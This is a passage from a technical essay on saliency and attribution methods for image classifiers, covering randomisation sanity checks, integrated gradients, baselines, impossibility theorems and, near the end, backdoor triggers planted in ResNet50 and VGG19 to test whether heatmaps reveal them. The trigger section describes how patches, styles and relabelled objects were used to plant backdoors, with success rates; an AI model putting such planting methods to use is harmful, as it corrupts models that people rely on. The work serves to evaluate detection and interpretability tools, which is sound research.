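Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 4 on the dog's head but 0.3 and 0.4 on the wall. If s is 0.2, the score has a standard deviation of 1.0 on the head and 0.1 on the wall. The head's score could be positive or negative, but it will usually be much further from zero than the wall's. A heatmap of absolute values would probably still show the animals.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a related result for a unit that receives random weights. If one of two equally large sets of activations is at least five times as strong as the other, then by their formula the weaker set has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more than the stronger set when the stronger set's contribution is positive. The theorem covers a single unit, but they saw the same pattern in a whole network. When they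 randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, features such as a face and the outline of a fish stayed prominent, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant.

After randomisation, a saliency map at the input can still show the photograph's outline, which exists without any training. The activations of mixed4d come from learned detectors, so a map made there with only the upper layers randomised would still depend on what the lower layers had learned. It would show where the detectors responded strongly, but not how their responses affected the score for "Labrador retriever".

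Adding up the channels doesn't remove this problem, although a similar step may have helped in a test on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated their test on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The integrated gradients scores changed when they randomised the model, even with the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores in each list. They think that positive and negative scores cancelled, and that the multiplier mattered little because the lists vary so little in magnitude. Scores would also partly cancel across the 528 channels of mixed4d, but total activation there can differ a lot between a dog's head and a blank wall.

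The signs of the scores and the comparison between classes are more informative than the bright patches. This is clearest at mixed5b because the attribution formula is exact there. If random numbers replace the final-layer weights, every location still shares the same weights for a given class, so locations on the dog with similar activations get similar scores, and the dog may still appear as one coherent patch. But the map for "Labrador retriever" may no longer favour the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" may no longer favour the cat. If the random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, each map would favour the correct animal half the time, and both would do so in one draw out of four.

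Maps that put two animals in the right places in one photograph are therefore only modest evidence. Success on ten photographs, each with a different pair of classes, would happen by chance about once in a million draws.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes gradient × input for every class and compares the results at each pixel. A pixel's score for the chosen class can become zero if the pixel matters more to other classes. With this change, gradient × input passes the tests. This makes sense because a bright pixel raises the absolute scores of all classes alike, and the comparison removes much of what the classes share.

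### When altered backward rules forget the class

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that change how scores are passed back through a network. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of these methods and found that only DeepLIFT depended properly on the later layers.

The explanation is clearest for the rule that Deep Taylor decomposition uses, which passes back only positive contributions. Going back through one layer multiplies a list of scores by a matrix. Under this rule the matrices contain no negative numbers, and each multiplication makes the lists for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" more alike. The matrices for ordinary gradients contain both positive and negative numbers, so the two lists can end up very different.

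A layer with two units is enough to show this. Suppose that the first unit passes 70% of its score to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. One class starts with its whole score in the first unit and the other with its whole score in the second:

| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
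| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.44 |

After a few more layers, the maps for the two classes would be practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. Rescaling the map for display then removes the difference in size. The last layer only affects the starting list, so randomising that layer changes the map very little.

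Sixt and colleagues measured this effect on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The affected methods produced almost the same map for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative scores influence each other as it passes them back through the layers. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, since it discards negative values at each ReLU and is no longer a linear operation. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that it tends to reconstruct the input.

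This affects the Segment Attribution Tables of Hinns and Martens. Their Chihuahua table used Deep Taylor decomposition on VGG16, one of the combinations that failed here. The high rank of the eyes may therefore partly reflect features that the method would mark for any class. Their watermark tables used LRP-Z, which is equivalent to gradient × input in networks of ReLUs, max pooling and linear layers. LRP-Z doesn't become insensitive to the class in this way.

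*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information that the network uses, and that it is a mistake to treat them as scores for parts of the input. Even if this is right, a map that hardly changes when the answer changes can't explain why the network chose "Labrador retriever".

### Does the pooling repair have the same fault?

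Spatial attribution in GoogLeNet also uses an altered backward rule, in which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues share each max-pooling window's gradient proportionally among its units. The argument about vanishing class differences doesn't seem to apply to this change, because it requires every matrix in a long chain to be free of negative numbers, and the convolutions still have both positive and negative weights. The backward matrix of ordinary max pooling already contains only zeros and ones, so the change replaces one non-negative matrix with another.

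Pooling also treats each channel separately, so sharing the gradient can blur it across neighbouring locations but can't turn evidence from an ear channel into evidence from a fur channel. Sixt and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion that methods lose class information because they ignore which unit in a pooling window was largest.

Both the repair and ordinary max pooling use activations to distribute a window's gradient, and these activations stay the same when the layers above are randomised. The repair could still make a map less faithful in other ways, for instance by giving credit to a unit that had no effect on the pooled maximum.

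Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Sixt and colleagues tested this exact method, activation × gradient at a hidden layer of GoogLeNet with the shared pooling gradient. Two related methods have passed randomisation tests, Grad-CAM on Inception v3 and, reportedly, *CAMERAS* on ResNet. Grad-CAM averages its gradients, and CAMERAS combines a layer's activations and gradients for copies of the photograph at several sizes, so neither result necessarily applies to this method. A direct test would randomise only the layers above mixed4d, keep the signs, and compare the maps for two classes over many photographs and many sets of random weights.

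### The dispute over the test

Passing can be too easy. SSIM, the measure in many of these comparisons, multiplies two factors for each patch of the maps A and B. The second is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patch, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C is a small constant. Binder and colleagues point out that random noise has a covariance of about zero with everything, so it gets a score close to the best possible. A noisy method can therefore do well because it is noisy, and gradients in ReLU networks do resemble noise.

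The same formula may explain why SSIM put Grad-CAM among the methods that changed least on Inception v3, together with the two guided methods, although the researchers judged that Grad-CAM passed. A Grad-CAM map enlarged from a coarse grid is very smooth, so both variances and the covariance are close to zero within a small patch. C then dominates, and the factor is close to 1 for almost any pair of such maps.

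A faithful map can also fail the randomisation test. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph, no weights in the layers above can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after those upper layers are randomised. In some networks, the output itself partly survives randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections that copy activations past a layer, its logits stayed clearly correlated with the originals. GoogLeNet has no skip connections, but the argument about the lake still applies to it.

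Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the prediction fell. The two results are compatible because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a method that outlines the object will highlight regions the prediction depends on, even if it would outline the same object for any class.

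Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make a similar point about the choice of task. When an image contains one object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both mark it. They built images containing two objects, such as a digit next to a shape, and trained networks on labels that depended on only one of them. The maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation then both marked the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. So guided backpropagation does respond to training when only one of two objects determines the label. The experiment doesn't show whether it responds to the last layer, because the trained and random networks differed in all their layers.

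Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revised versions of the weight test. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the maps become after randomisation, without using a similarity measure. This avoids the problem with SSIM, but relies on the assumption that a random network should have a more complex map. That assumption is plausible for pixels but less certain for mixed5b, where random final weights can still produce a smooth patch over the dog.

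None of these critics rejects the requirement that an explanation should depend on the network it explains. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass.

### What a pass is worth

Researchers still use randomisation checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists failing these checks as a typical fault of methods that alter the backward rules, such as guided backpropagation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the top-down test to HiT, a new kind of image classifier. The maps changed a great deal by rank correlation and somewhat less by ordinary correlation. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses.

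That conclusion goes too far. A method that fails the test can't explain what a particular network learned, because its maps would be much the same if the network had learned nothing. But passing shows only that the maps depend on the weights. For example, flipping the gradient map of the dog-and-cat photograph from left to right would put the evidence for "Labrador retriever" on the cat's side. The flipped map would still pass, because it would change just as much as the original when the weights became random.

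## Saturated and interacting units: where the linear approximation fails

A map can pass every randomisation test and still give a location the wrong score. Activation times gradient is exact at mixed5b, but at mixed4d it relies on a linear approximation that holds only close to the photograph's activations. Functions of two detectors show what can go wrong further away.

### Two small functions

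Let a be the activation of an ear detector and b the activation of a snout detector, both equal to 1. Suppose first that the output is

min(1, a + b).

Either detector alone would bring this capped sum to its maximum of 1. With both active, a + b is 2, so a slight change in either activation doesn't affect the output. Both gradients are 0, and activation times gradient gives the ear 0 and the snout 0, although the output is 1. This is called saturation. Now suppose that the output is

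a · b.

The product is also 1, but it depends on both detectors. The gradient with respect to a is b, the gradient with respect to b is a, and both are 1. Each detector therefore gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

Each of the four scores is correct on its own. Silencing the ear detector leaves the capped sum at 1 and lowers the product from 1 to 0, as the scores of 0 and 1 predict. But adding the scores gives wrong predictions. Silencing both detectors lowers each output by 1, while the added scores predict a drop of 0 for the capped sum and 2 for the product. Spatial attribution adds 528 such scores at every location of mixed4d.

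GoogLeNet can compute both kinds of function. The capped sum equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). A ReLU network can't multiply two activations exactly, but ReLU(a + b − 1) behaves similarly. At a = b = 1 it has the same output and gradients as the product, and if either activation then drops to zero, so does the output. A dog-head detector that stays at zero until it gets enough input from snout, eye and fur detectors would work like this.

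### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use an even simpler example of saturation, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Even the single score is wrong here, because setting x back to 0 would lower the output by 1. The paper proposes a rule called sensitivity, which gradients break: if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.

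Integrated gradients, their own method, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the ear and the snout with a baseline of zero, both activations equal α along the way. The gradient of the capped sum is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. The gradient of the product with respect to a is b, which equals α, so it also averages 0.5. In both functions each detector gets 0.5, and the scores add up to the output.

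The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

At mixed4d, the same method would run the upper layers on the activations αh instead of h and average the gradients. The ten-step average that Melander and colleagues used on ResNet-50 is a coarse version of this. With a baseline of zero, the 196 location scores would add up to the logit minus the logit for a blank mixed4d. The blank-layer logit is fixed for each class, whereas the plain gradient leaves a remainder that changes with the photograph. This method needs one backward pass per step instead of one in total.

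### The order in which units switch on

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. Suppose we raise the ear from 0 to 1 first and then the snout. In the product, raising the ear does nothing while the snout is at zero, so the ear gets no credit. Raising the snout then takes the output from 0 to 1, so the snout gets all the credit. In the capped sum, the first detector to rise gets all the credit.

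| Scores for ear, snout | min(1, a + b) | a · b |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ear first, then snout | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Snout first, then ear | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Straight line | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All three paths satisfy completeness, so we can't use the total to decide which split is right. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with axioms. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. Others require that a feature with no effect on the function scores zero, and that a weighted sum of two networks gets the weighted sum of their attributions. Only path methods satisfy these axioms together with completeness, by a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that are interchangeable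 and have equal values.

Averages over several paths can satisfy the axioms too. The Shapley–Shubik method averages over every order in which the features could switch on. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, it gives each feature 0.5, while integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0 because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". They also object on practical grounds that 10,000 pixels have far too many orders to go through.

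*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance, and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that don't. The pooling repair for GoogLeNet also violates it. If a pooling window contains activations of 3, 1 and 2, sharing the gradient in proportion to activation gives them 50%, 17% and 33%. Taking the maximum of the first two, then comparing the result with the third, computes the same function, but proportional sharing now gives 45%, 15% and 40%. The difference is small in this example, but it arises only because the program computes the maximum in two steps instead of one.

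At a hidden layer, the path can either follow the activations as the photograph fades in from black or run straight between their starting and final values. The choice can change the scores at mixed4d, where the activations don't all rise at the same rate during the fade. If the snout detector reached full strength at half brightness and the ear detector started only then, the ear would get all the credit for the product of their activations. A straight line in mixed4d would split that credit equally. At mixed5b, where the gradient is constant, every path gives the same scores.

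### The GoogLeNet experiment

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the pixels of several photographs, with a GoogLeNet classifier and a black baseline image. They multiplied each photograph by its scores and showed the result next to a picture made with gradient × input. They judged that integrated gradients better reflected the distinctive features of the images, and they say the plain gradient highlighted irrelevant features in the fireboat photograph.

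The comparison includes no measurements, and the display makes it hard to judge by eye. With a black baseline, the formula already multiplies the average gradient by the pixel value, and the display then multiplies the result by the pixel value again. The randomisation tests showed that even one such multiplication can keep an object's outline visible in the map from a network with random weights.

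The choice of output may have made the gradients look worse than they would in spatial attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues define the network's output as a number between 0 and 1, and label their pictures with softmax scores. When a probability is already 0.99, raising the logit by 1 brings it only to 0.996, so the probability saturates even if the logit keeps growing. Spatial attribution uses logits, which avoids this saturation but not saturation inside the network.

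In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", Sundararajan, Taly and Yan relied on axioms because they couldn't find an empirical test that separated the effects of altering an image from faults in the network or the attribution method. For example, if the class score falls when the highest-scoring pixels are deleted, the reason may be that the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. Their most convincing case comes from chemistry, where atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. This led them to inspect the network, and they confirmed without another heatmap that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

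### What the baseline decides

Attribution to pixels or detectors explains the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline, so the scores depend on the baseline chosen. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline. The dark coat of a black Labrador would get no credit even if the network relied on it. An average grey baseline could give the coat credit, but it might reduce the credit given to a grey elephant.

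Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the alteration. A black image and an image of pure noise both qualify. They note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, though a cleaner picture isn't necessarily more faithful.

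Two later methods modify integrated gradients mainly by changing the path. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, vary the blur of the image, which lets them estimate the scale at which a network recognises an object. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, observe that integrated gradients often produce noisy scores in regions unrelated to the predicted class, and adapt the path to reduce this noise.

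In a hidden layer, a baseline of zero means that every detector is inactive at once, which probably no photograph causes at mixed4d. The upper layers never learned to handle this state, so their logits for it may not be neutral. Anyone who wants to use this baseline can check the logits by running the upper layers on zeros.

With a zero baseline, a missing feature also can't receive credit or blame. Suppose the ear detector's activation is 0, its average over many photographs is 0.4, and its gradient for "hog" is constant at 0.5 between those two values. Measured from zero, the detector scores 0. Measured from the average, it scores (0 − 0.4) × 0.5 = −0.2, so the missing ear counts against "hog". Each score is correct for its baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them alongside the heatmap.

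### Adding a constant to every image

A harmless change to the data shows how much depends on the reference point. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and corrected the biases of the first layer. If a unit computes w·x + b, and m is the constant added to the images, the corrected bias is b − w·m, so the unit computes

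w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

The original and shifted networks have the same activations, outputs and gradients, and both are 98.3% accurate, but gradient × input gives them different maps. In the original network, the black background scores zero. In the shifted network, black is −1 and white is 0, so the fully white parts of the digit score zero and the background gets nonzero scores.

Kindermans and colleagues then tried a less uniform constant, an image of a checkered box, and again corrected the biases.

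| Method | Subtract 1 from every pixel | Add a checkered box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient × input | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different |
| Deep Taylor, zero reference (LRP) | Different | Different |
| Deep Taylor, PatternAttribution reference | Same map | Same map |

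For the gradient and guided backpropagation, the second column follows from the researchers' argument that these maps depend only on weights and activations, which the shift doesn't alter. The first shift doesn't change attributions made with the black baseline because the researchers define black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifts with the images. PatternAttribution derives its reference from how the training data vary, so a constant cancels out. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

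They could also choose the constant shift so that the map showed a picture of their choice. If the shift is a drawing of a cat divided by the gradient for one digit, minus that digit, gradient × input reproduces the cat exactly. When they limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible, a cat still appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline.

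Integrated gradients would have given the same map each time if the researchers had also added the constant to the baseline, since the difference x − x′ and the gradients along the path would then be unchanged. The problem therefore lies in choosing the baseline. The input that counts as "nothing" can't be identified from the network's outputs on digits, and a fixed rule such as "use zeros" can pick the wrong one. Normalising the data first would undo these particular shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it wouldn't guard against every transformation.

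This version of the experiment doesn't affect spatial attribution at mixed4d. The corrected first layer outputs the same values as before (apart from the image border, where GoogLeNet pads with zeros), so the hidden activations and their gradients don't change. Someone could still add 1 to every mixed4d activation and correct the biases above it, which would change every location's score by the sum of its gradients without affecting the logits. A good reason not to do this is that a ReLU gives zero a meaning that a pixel value of zero doesn't have.

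### The 2018 defence

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* appeared after these criticisms and responds to them in a section on whether its interfaces deserve trust. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues write that there is reason to think none of the existing attribution methods is quite right, and they expect that readers could replace their own formula with a better one. They also ask whether attribution itself might be flawed, since an output can result from interactions between inputs, such as path dependence. An interface could show readers how much the scores depend on the path, but they worry more that path dependence might dominate the scores.

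They believe it doesn't, because the mapping between adjacent layers is "essentially linear" and because, for layers further apart, they found attribution from high-level features more consistent than attribution to the input.

The first reason is partly right, because a unit's value before its ReLU is a weighted sum of its inputs, and every path gives the same answer for a weighted sum. But a single ReLU can make the answer depend on the path. In ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is the ear and b is the snout, raising a from 0 to 1 and then b gives the snout all the credit, and the reverse order gives it all to the ear. Between adjacent layers, the path therefore doesn't matter if the attribution explains the sum before the ReLU, or if the ReLU stays on throughout. Detectors that need several parts at once have a negative bias, so with a baseline of zero, their ReLU is off at the start of the path.

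The second reason, for which they give no figures, is plausible, because path dependence must vanish by mixed5b and fewer ReLUs remain to cause it closer to that layer. But scores can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, if ears and snouts saturated the same detector in every photograph, activation × gradient would give them zero each time.

Later work has narrowed the question but not settled it for GoogLeNet. Ablations by Melander and colleagues support attribution in the hidden layers of ResNet-50, but mostly with the averaged gradient rather than the simple product. A direct test would compute the scores at mixed4d along several paths for many photographs and compare each set of scores with the effect of silencing groups of detectors.

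### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated gradients give the capped sum and the product the same scores, 0.5 and 0.5, so nobody could tell from the scores which function produced them. But near a = b = 1, a slightly stronger ear raises the product and leaves the capped sum unchanged.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, where "linear" means that if features don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own. This includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which uses Shapley averages. The theorem is about whether a user can tell from a feature's score alone how the output responds to that feature near its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

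The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Under these conditions, no rule based on the score beats random guessing. A rule's worst success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof relies on the model being free to vary outside the neighbourhood. With one feature, completeness forces the score to equal F(x) − F(x′), whatever F does in between. For an ear activation of 2 and a baseline of 0, the functions x/2 and min(x, 3 − x) both go from 0 to 1, so both give the ear a score of 1, even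 though the first is rising at 2 and the second is falling.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient answers the local question correctly if the change is small enough. This supports activation × gradient, which isn't complete and so falls outside the theorem. A location's score, when computed with the true gradient, is the rate at which the logit changes as everything detected there gets proportionally stronger. The scores for the product add up to 2 because making both detectors 1% stronger raises the output by about 2%. This rate is exact, and the score is wrong only when used to estimate what would happen if the detectors' activations dropped to zero.

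Integrated gradients might still be useful for a particular trained network, because training might avoid the functions used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well attribution methods could be used to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

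The image result is only weak evidence against the linear approximation in GoogLeNet, because it came from changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and a single pixel rarely affects the output much. It is not known whether the approximation is more accurate for the 528 detectors at one location.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They estimate that, if the model's output can't change too steeply, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% reliability whether the model responds to small changes in ten pixels. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Simpler questions take less computation. Silencing each location of mixed4d in turn takes 196 runs of the upper layers, and silencing every pair takes 19,110, which would reveal many of the interactions that a heatmap doesn't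 show.

### Correlated detectors

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues set aside "technicalities about correlated inputs", but later researchers have used correlated inputs to prove impossibility results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It calls this more surprising than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which needs a rich set of models. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In both small functions, a group score of 1 for the ear and snout together is correct, and it doesn't need to be divided between them.

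The six groups of GoogLeNet detectors found in the dog-and-cat photograph partly address the problem of interacting units. They may not solve it, because the factorization groups detectors that fire together, and two detectors can interact without belonging to the same group.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another. (A complete ranking orders every pair of features, which is different from completeness in integrated gradients.) The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently. If two ear channels almost always fire together, a network from one training run might rely on the first, and a network from another run might rely on the second. This seriously limits claims about what image classifiers use in general,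 but it matters less for a map of one fixed GoogLeNet, which only has to be faithful to that network.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a different complaint, which applies even to linear models. Suppose an ear channel responds to ears plus glare, another channel to glare alone, and the network subtracts the second from the first. With an ear of strength 1 and glare of strength 2, the channels have activations of 3 and 2, and their scores are 3 and −2. The glare channel gets a large score although glare has nothing to do with the class. The article counts this as a defect of many popular methods, including integrated gradients. The score is right as a description of what the network uses, because the network does use the glare channel. It would mislead a reader who took it to mean that glare is evidence against the animal.

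### Attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a two-player game that starts at the output and moves towards the input. At each ReLU, the current player either stops or continues to an earlier unit, and the turn passes to the opponent when the route crosses a negative connection weight. The players' best strategies determine how much weight each route carries. The gradient of an input is the weight of the routes that reach it on one player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the other's. A second version of the game yields a family of LRP rules.

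This keeps information that a heatmap loses. An input can score zero either because no route reaches it or because strong positive and negative routes cancel. The framework can also compare routes, which separates trained from randomised networks even where their maps look alike.

It doesn't remove saturation. In 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the ReLU is off when both detectors equal 1, so the player stops there and never reaches the ear or the snout. An optional change lets the player continue past an inactive ReLU with some probability. In its simplest setting, this would give each detector a score of about 0.16 instead of 0, but the two scores would add up to only about 0.32, well short of the output of 1.

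The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, a modified LRP rule was better than all the methods it was compared with at placing attribution on the right part of the image. This helps locate an object, but a method can place its scores on a dog and still divide them incorrectly between the ear and the snout.

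## Planted triggers: do the maps help people find what a network relies on?

There is no known correct answer to compare a GoogLeNet heatmap with, because there is no record of which cues the network learned to use in training. For example, nobody can look up how much of a "Labrador retriever" logit came from the dog's ears and how much from its snout.

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand what a network will use. They paste the same small picture, such as a smiley, onto a few training photographs and relabel those photographs "bullfrog". The trained network then labels a photograph of a bus with a smiley on it "bullfrog". The smiley is the trigger, and security researchers call the planted behaviour a trojan or a backdoor. The bus alone would not have produced this label, so a faithful map for "bullfrog" should mark the smiley.

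### Twelve triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers of three types in a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet. This took two more passes through the training photographs and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 2.9 percentage points. The last column shows how often a trigger produced the planted answer on new photographs.

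| Type | What the researchers changed | Share of photographs | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a 64×64-pixel picture at a random position | 1 in 3,000 | Smiley → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | Repainted the whole photograph in a texture | 1 in 3,000 | Elephant skin → ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Changed only the label of photographs that already contained the object | About 1 in 1,500 | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

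Half of the patch and style triggers work on any photograph. The others work only on photographs of one class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but should have no effect on a bus. To teach the network this difference, the researchers also added the star to photographs of other things and left their labels alone. They blurred the edges of all the patches so that the network couldn't learn to respond to a sharp border.

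### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested saliency maps only on the patch triggers, whose exact position they knew. They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs containing patches, using the ResNet50 and a VGG19 with the same patch triggers planted in it. Ten of the methods rely on gradients, and the other six alter the input and measure how the output changes.

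The true mask for each photograph is 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. A map's score is its pixel-by-pixel correlation with this mask, so a perfect map scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. The average difference between map and mask would be a poor measure because a patch covers only 8% of a 224×224 photograph, so a blank map would differ from the mask by just 0.08 on average.

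The researchers also scored an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion consistently beat it. Occlusion covers one region of the photograph at a time and records how much the output changes. The plain gradient map, LIME and three other methods that alter the input did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The researchers do not list integrated gradients, gradient × input or guided backpropagation among the methods that did better.

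This is a poor result, because the researchers made the task easy by supplying photographs that contained the trigger. An engineer looking for an unknown fault may have no such photographs. An engineer who had twenty of them, all wrongly labelled "bullfrog" and showing a smiley, would have little need for a heatmap. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that a saliency map can only reveal features in data the user already has, and that examining the network's answers on that data may work just as well.

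They prefer methods that create pictures of possible triggers from scratch. In a survey, 1,000 people looked at such pictures and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, which adjusts an image generator until its pictures fool the network, people chose correctly 47% of the time. With the pictures from all nine methods shown together, they chose correctly 49% of the time.

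People who saw feature visualizations of the planted class answered correctly 12% or 37% of the time, depending on how the program represented the image during optimisation. Visualizations of ten inner neurons that strongly raised the class's score did no better with the first representation and worse with the second (24%). Explaining an answer with pictures of a few neurons is therefore risky, because the pictures can be accurate for each neuron and still not reveal the trigger, which many neurons may detect together.

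Casper and colleagues conclude that methods which create pictures achieve more than saliency maps do, with less to work from, but they had people judge the pictures and used a formula to score the maps. A map that evenly marked a quarter of the patch, perhaps the smiley's eyes and mouth, and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, yet anyone who saw it would find the trigger at once. A fair comparison would require showing the maps to people too.

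### What a planted trigger leaves out

A network learns a planted trigger unusually strongly, so Casper and colleagues expect triggers to be easier to find than ordinary faults. This makes failures to find triggers more worrying, but Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much a failure on their benchmark counts against a method.

The ranking of the methods may not carry over to natural features either. Occlusion suits a compact patch that causes the answer on its own. Saturation can make its results misleading, because covering an ear changes nothing if the snout alone is enough. The researchers mention that occlusion also has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

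The true mask can also be wrong for some triggers. The green star produces "orangutan" only on a wallet, so the wallet is part of the cause, and a faithful map should mark some of it. The scoring would count the marked wallet pixels as errors.

Even a perfect mask shows only where the cue is. The mask would be the same whether the network responds to the smiley's yellow colour, its round outline or its face. Pasting a plain yellow disc onto the bus would help distinguish these possibilities. Splitting the location scores by channel could also suggest which feature mattered.

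None of the 16 methods was spatial attribution at a hidden layer. The closest was guided Grad-CAM, which fails the randomisation tests. The experiment would be easy to repeat on GoogLeNet, where a 64-pixel patch covers about 4 by 4 locations at mixed4d.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

Most evaluations use ordinary networks and have no true mask, so they alter the photograph instead. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and records the probability of the class after each step. An insertion test starts from a degraded photograph and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) uses versions in which deleted pixels become black and insertion starts from a blurred copy.

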